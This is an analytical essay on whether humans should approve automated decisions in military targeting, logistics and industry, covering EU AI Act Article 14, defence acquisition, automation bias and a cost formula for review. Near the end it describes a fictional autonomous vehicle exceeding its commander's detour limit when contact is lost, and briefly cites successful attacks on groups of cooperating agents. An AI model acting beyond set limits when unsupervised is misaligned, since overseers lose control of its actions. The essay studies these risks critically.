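Both court rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither settles whether a person must approve a strike. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". With several suppliers available, a refusal by one is much less likely to hold up the department's plans.

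Google's contract reportedly states that the military should not use the company's AI for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human supervision and control. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The wording is as flexible as the directive's, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the government to check whether the military has followed the contract.

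Even the limits that Anthropic wanted to keep would have protected only a small part of human review. Central Command maintains that people made the final decision on every target in Iran. If so, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would have allowed all of those strikes, no matter how old the intelligence was or how brief the check. A contract could address these problems more directly by requiring the software to show the age of its data and record what the approver saw.

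### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the Pentagon's directive in describing what a human supervisor needs. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
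- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, with measures that suit the risk and the setting. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a firm could comply by supervising a system that acts on its own.

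The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14, its human oversight requirement, would therefore not apply to Fire Factory or Maven even if a European army bought them. Article 14 also doesn't cover much industrial planning software, because the Act classifies a system as high-risk by its use, not by how much money or stock it controls.

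| What the software does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Orders stock for a supermarket | No |
| Assigns lorry drivers according to distance | Probably not |
| Assigns lorry drivers according to how they have behaved or performed | Yes |
| Acts as a safety component in running an electricity, gas or water supply | Yes |
| Chooses the cheapest mix of power stations | Probably not |

The last two rows differ because the Act's introduction describes a safety component as something that protects infrastructure or people but is not needed for the infrastructure to work. A grid cannot run without dispatch, so ordinary dispatch software probably does not fit that description. Article 14 would therefore not stop a European grid operator from automating the approval step that PJM's dispatchers still perform, though electricity rules might.

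The two lorry examples show that the Act focuses mainly on how decisions affect people. Software that judges a driver's conduct can damage the driver's livelihood. If Amazon's buying software orders 100,000 unwanted toys, Amazon bears most of the cost, and the order does not trigger Article 14.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay was meant to give companies time to obtain technical standards, but it means Article 14 may have had little effect on workplaces by the end of 2026.

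### When the paperwork is complete but the reviewer cannot judge

A rule can require human oversight without ensuring that anyone tests that oversight. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined this problem in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. A programme first produces plans for areas such as testing, cybersecurity and support, and officials then decide whether it can proceed to development and delivery.

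Lugo and Davis followed a hypothetical programme through the planning stage. Its software combined images, radar and intercepted signals, then recommended targets to a person who made the final decision. They rated the department's guidance as explicit, partial or absent on each of five concerns.

| Concern | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Programmes have to find the AI-specific advice in separate documents |
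| Data | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where data came from or how well people labelled it |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Updates and monitoring | Partial | No set trigger for retraining or a new review when performance falls |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required oversight plan or review before development starts |

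The department has principles on accountability and human control, but the core instruction for the pathway does not require officials to check that an operator can supervise or override the system before the programme moves on.

Suppose the imaginary programme completes every required plan. In tests its software labels 95% of vehicles correctly, and the officers who will use it learn that figure. A year later the contractor retrains the model, and the programme office treats the new version as a routine update. The new version still does well in clear weather but labels only 60% of vehicles correctly in dust. On a dusty day, it draws the usual box around a water tanker and labels it a missile launcher. An officer remembers that the software is nearly always right and approves a strike on the tanker.

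The programme has followed its procedures, and an officer with full authority to refuse has approved the target, but the officer had no way to know that the software had become less reliable. Investigators may later be unable to tell whether the cause was bad data, a flaw in the new model or the wrong settings, because nobody had to keep a record connecting the three.

Lugo and Davis also examined an ordinary flight-planning program and found the existing process generally adequate for it. A planner can check a proposed route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather, and the program gives the same answer each time. Much resource-allocation software works like this, but Alibaba's DeepStock, which engineers retrain regularly, is closer to the targeting example.

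One analyst assigned all the ratings for a hypothetical programme, using documents available in November 2025. A capable programme office could write its own oversight plan and set its own triggers for review. The analysis therefore shows which failures the rules allow, but not how often they happen.

Lugo and Davis recommend a separate route for AI within the pathway, which would require plans to cover human oversight and set clear triggers for retraining, rollback and renewed approval. The requirement would make oversight harder to overlook, but a programme could still treat the plan as routine paperwork. Officials would learn more by testing operators with planted errors before the programme proceeds and again after each major update, when operators' earlier experience with the software may no longer apply.

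## The arguments for and against removing human approval

A firm that plants errors to test its reviewers may find that they catch very few. It then has to decide whether to improve the review or drop it.

### Speed and volume

The argument that human approval takes too long is strongest in war, because an opponent may act while a staff is still reviewing a plan. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that US military staffs, whose structure dates to Napoleon, are too slow for fighting in which AI agents act in milliseconds. They want smaller staffs that use AI to combine intelligence and recommend actions, so that decisions take minutes instead of days. They also expect China to attack US decision networks, and a unit that needs approval from a headquarters it can't reach may be unable to act.

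Even so, they want people to verify the software's recommendations and take over if networks fail. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the need for people.

Most of the time that planning software saves comes from faster drafting. If software cut a 72-hour planning process to ten minutes, a 20-minute review would bring the total to half an hour, still 144 times faster. Review becomes impractical when the whole decision has to fit into seconds. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that industrial plants must automate responses needed that quickly. If the response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

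*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI labour will be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". A manager could treat this as a reason to stop reviewing orders. But if the error rate stays the same, a thousand times as many orders contain a thousand times as many errors. If reviewing one order is worth the cost, reviewing all of them is too, as long as the firm can find enough good reviewers. Volume becomes a problem when the number of orders grows without an increase in reviewers.

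### Accuracy, consistency and attention

One argument for removing human approval draws on a large body of research measuring how accurately people judge software's recommendations. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews much of this research. People often reject accurate recommendations and accept inaccurate ones. US judges frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Explaining the software's reasoning did not reliably help, and sometimes increased people's trust in wrong answers.

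The best reply is that people may decide some cases better than the software, even if they would do worse overall. In the experiments on ordering, people improved on the software's decisions when they had information the software lacked. A firm can keep human review for those cases.

Software is also more consistent, since a program will normally treat identical cases alike, which matters a great deal to a defendant. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a commentary on Bainbridge's work, defends human variability as "an indispensable asset". A dispatcher who avoids the usual route because of a flood, for example, is usefully inconsistent. But variability is only an asset when it reflects relevant facts, and the judges' harsher treatment of Black defendants did not reflect any.

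Supporters of automation also hope to free people's attention for difficult cases. Annett and Giordano describe the US military's aim as streamlining routine tasks so that operators can concentrate on "what matters most". In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of blame after accidents, Elish (2019) cites research finding that free time does not necessarily improve judgement, and that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases.

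In Bainbridge's account of industrial plants, people who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who steps in suddenly has to decide without that knowledge. The attention that automation frees is more useful when people keep doing the difficult work themselves, as Alibaba's buyers did when they continued to order fast-selling goods.

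### Missing facts and repeated errors

Nobody can program a system for every event, and Elish notes that most accidents involve circumstances the designers did not anticipate. A person may know about one of those circumstances, such as a flooded road.

Green doubts that people can reliably add what the software leaves out, because they give extra weight to whatever it emphasises. If the software ignores something important, Green wants its owner to add the missing factor or stop using the software. This is good advice for a factor that comes up often, such as a sales promotion, but less helpful when a dispatcher hears about a flood ten minutes before the trucks leave.

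Software can also repeat an error much faster than a person can. Annett and Giordano warn that the risk grows when officers judge results with the same data that informed the decision. A supply program that underestimates how many shells every battery uses, for example, could mark its deliveries as sufficient because they match its own estimates, even while the batteries run short.

AI agents add other ways for errors to spread. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for the Brazilian armed forces and cites evidence that agents become less reliable as tasks get longer. It also cites tests in which some attacks on groups of cooperating agents succeeded every time when the system lacked adequate safeguards.

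Engineers can correct a program once and fix the fault everywhere, which is much easier than retraining hundreds of buyers. Approving decisions one by one is also a poor way to find some repeated errors. If every delivery is 5% too small, each one looks normal, and somebody has to compare the totals to notice the problem.

### Skills and escalation

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation weakens the skills people need when it fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner tends to overcorrect. An operator who has only watched a screen for years may have lost this skill, and usually has to take over after something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that those operators' successors would never learn to do so.

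She proposed that operators control the process for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. Simulators can teach general strategies, but they cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. That investment would offset some of the labour savings.

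Keeping an approval step doesn't preserve dispatchers' planning skills, because clicking "accept" gives them no practice in making a plan. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, Joey Gagnard similarly worries that reducing military planning to a button click could weaken officers' critical analysis.

Gagnard is more concerned about escalation. If rival countries let AI agents manage their forces, the time for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds. One side's software might mistake an exercise for an attack and move missiles, and the other side's software might respond before the two governments could talk.

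Supporters of faster response can reply that a country that alone pauses for human approval may be hit first. Gagnard therefore proposes a treaty with verified human supervision on all sides. A country could also limit the danger on its own by automating missile interceptors while requiring human approval for a counterstrike. The scenario is a forecast, and Gagnard cites no case of it happening.

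### Who gets the blame

Gagnard writes that when software makes an error, it is legally unclear whether the developer, the operator or the commander is responsible. Annett and Giordano think greater autonomy makes this worse by spreading authority among them. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a system, so a chain of responsibility always exists. That is true, but outsiders may still be unable to trace that chain, as the Minab school strike shows.

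Elish argues that an approver can end up with too much of the blame. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the operators mistakenly shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

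After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off.

Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, plaintiffs and journalists blamed the manufacturer and its software. Elish suggests that this was partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard about the accidents, and because the technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Operators can also deserve some of the blame. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, should have had enough time and knowledge to recover from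 a stall, although poor training and confusing controls made recovery harder.

An organisation can assign blame more fairly if it records what the approver saw and how long they had to decide. It also needs to treat mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections alike. Gagnard warns that if an army punishes a commander who ignores the software and loses, later commanders will follow it blindly.

Another criticism, from Green, is that requiring a human reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. With a detective in place to check the matches, the department could keep using software it might otherwise have struggled to defend.

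Green opposes letting the software run unsupervised. He argues that before using it, public agencies should have to show that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. Reliable software can decide mostly alone when the decision needs little discretion. When the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable, people should decide without it. For mixed cases, Green recommends experiments.

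This would be excessive for a supermarket's soap orders, and secrecy would make public approval difficult for military targeting. But a military could still test its reviewers first.

### Competition

Organisations may remove approval even if they would all be better off keeping it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose ground to those that hand substantial control to AI. Suppose two rival firms face these profits, in millions of dollars:

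| | Rival keeps approval | Rival removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps approval | 10 | 5 |
| Firm removes approval | 14 | 8 |

Each firm earns more by removing human approval, whatever its rival does. But if both remove it, neither gains an advantage over the other and both suffer more errors, so each earns 8 instead of the 10 it would earn if both kept approval.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work, and that this incentive will weaken as AI replaces human workers. Firms also have less reason to train planners they expect to replace, which makes replacement more likely.

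Liability can change the incentives. If removing approval exposed each firm to $5 million in expected damages or fines, a firm that removed it would earn $9 million instead of $14 million, or $3 million instead of $8 million, depending on what its rival did. Keeping approval would then be more profitable in either case.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that competition led to dangerous working practices in mining, in meatpacking and on steamboats until regulation made companies bear more of the cost. They also compare self-driving car companies. Waymo, which was cautious, has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause those failures, though their sample is only four companies (the fourth is Tesla).

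Narayanan and Kapoor accept that liability worked differently for social media, because it is hard to prove that a company's algorithm caused a particular harm. Resource allocation can cause harms that are easy to trace and harms that are not. A customer can easily trace a missed delivery to a haulage firm, but nobody will sue the firm because its dispatchers have forgotten how to plan. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. Liability is likely to be weaker for military uses, because many of the people harmed live in another country and cannot take their business elsewhere.

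Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes the problem worse. They pay little attention to strikes, political opposition and differences between countries' laws, which could all slow it down. Kulveit and colleagues do expect people to use the state to resist, but think companies will use their growing wealth to influence the state too. Their prediction is most convincing where the harm is hard to trace and the companies that benefit can shape the rules.

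### When approval pays

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. It compares the likelihood and cost of missed failures and false alarms. The same reasoning gives a test for approval, which pays when:

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + D

- p is the chance that a plan is wrong
- d is the share of wrong plans the reviewer catches
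- L is the loss avoided by each catch
- f is the share of good plans the reviewer mistakenly changes
- M is the cost of each mistaken change
- D is the cost of delay and labour for each plan

Suppose 2% of a firm's plans are wrong. A human reviewer catches half of these, saving $100,000 each time, but also spoils 5% of the good plans at a cost of $5,000 each. Each review costs $300. The expected gain per plan is 0.02 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $1,000, and the expected cost is 0.98 × 0.05 × $5,000 + $300 = $545.

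| Situation | Gain per plan | Cost per plan | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1,000 | $545 | Yes |
| Inattention cuts d to 0.1 | $200 | $545 | No |
| d is 0.1, but L is $1 million | $2,000 | $545 | Yes |
| Better software cuts p to 0.01, with d still 0.5 and L $100,000 | $500 | $548 | No |

With the original costs, the reviewer has to catch at least 27% of wrong plans. The firm can measure the reviewer's catch rate, d, by planting errors, but it may have to guess the loss, L, for disasters that have never happened.

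The values also affect one another. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Better software may therefore reduce both p and d. If p falls to 0.01 and d to 0.1, the gain is only $100 per plan. Approval is then no longer worth its cost, partly because the software makes fewer errors and partly because the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

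Shortening the review can also cost more than it saves. If a shorter review costs $100 instead of $300 but catches only 20% of wrong plans, the net benefit of approval drops from $455 to $55.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each plan separately, although catching one error may reveal a fault that would have spoiled thousands of later plans. It also leaves out the skills people keep by making decisions. A company may enter only its own losses for L, even when customers or bystanders would suffer much more. Including those people's losses could justify a review that looks wasteful in the company's accounts.

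The formula also leaves out the moral claim that a person should decide whether to kill someone. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urges states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The formula could in principle include the danger to civilians as part of L, but someone who holds the moral claim would object even to a machine that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

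The hardest objection to answer is that the additional civilians would die for the sake of that principle. The principle also supports careful human decisions much more strongly than it supports approval as a formality, since a quick click does little to honour it. Governments remain divided, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a mandate for a treaty in November.

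### Between approval and autonomy

An organisation can set limits in advance and let the software act within them. A retailer might forbid any order for more than a year's stock. People set the limit when they have time to think, and applying it takes almost no effort. But, like the value limits in factory software, it catches only errors in the quantity it restricts. It will also block the rare large order that makes sense.

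Another option is to require human approval only for plans in which an error would cost more than a set threshold. With the original numbers, the formula gives a starting point of $545 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = $54,500. If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, the threshold rises to $272,500. Reviewing fewer plans may improve the reviewer's attention and so lower the threshold.

The threshold can also depend on the type of decision. Braga and colleagues would give agents the most freedom in administrative work, where they could only produce reports and analyses. A commander would have to approve operational plans, and anything that affected weapons would stay under direct human control. To measure the burden of this oversight, they would track how often people override the agents and how long approval takes. But an administrative report can still mislead the commander, for example by overstating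 the stock of ammunition.

Checking a sample of decisions after they take effect avoids delay altogether. Suppose a retailer's software makes 1,000 decisions a day, 2% of them wrong, and staff check a random 50 afterwards. If they recognise half the errors they see, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one on a given day and a 92% chance over five days. The retailer can then correct the fault and cancel any orders that have not shipped. Sampling suits small, reversible decisions and frequent errors. A check made afterwards cannot undo an air strike, and a sample could easily miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 decisions.

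Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander gives the machine a purpose and limits, as they would a junior officer, and lets it decide how to carry out the mission. They argue that direct control slows autonomous systems down and can fail when an enemy jams communications.

In one fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through.

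Hepworth and colleagues present this as good use of initiative, and for a wounded soldier it probably is. However, the 5% limit stopped working as soon as the commander was out of reach. If a strike drone treated a lost connection the same way, enemy jamming could remove the commander's limits. Commanders who delegate control therefore need to decide beforehand what the machine should do if nobody answers. An ambulance can carry on, but a strike drone should normally hold its fire.
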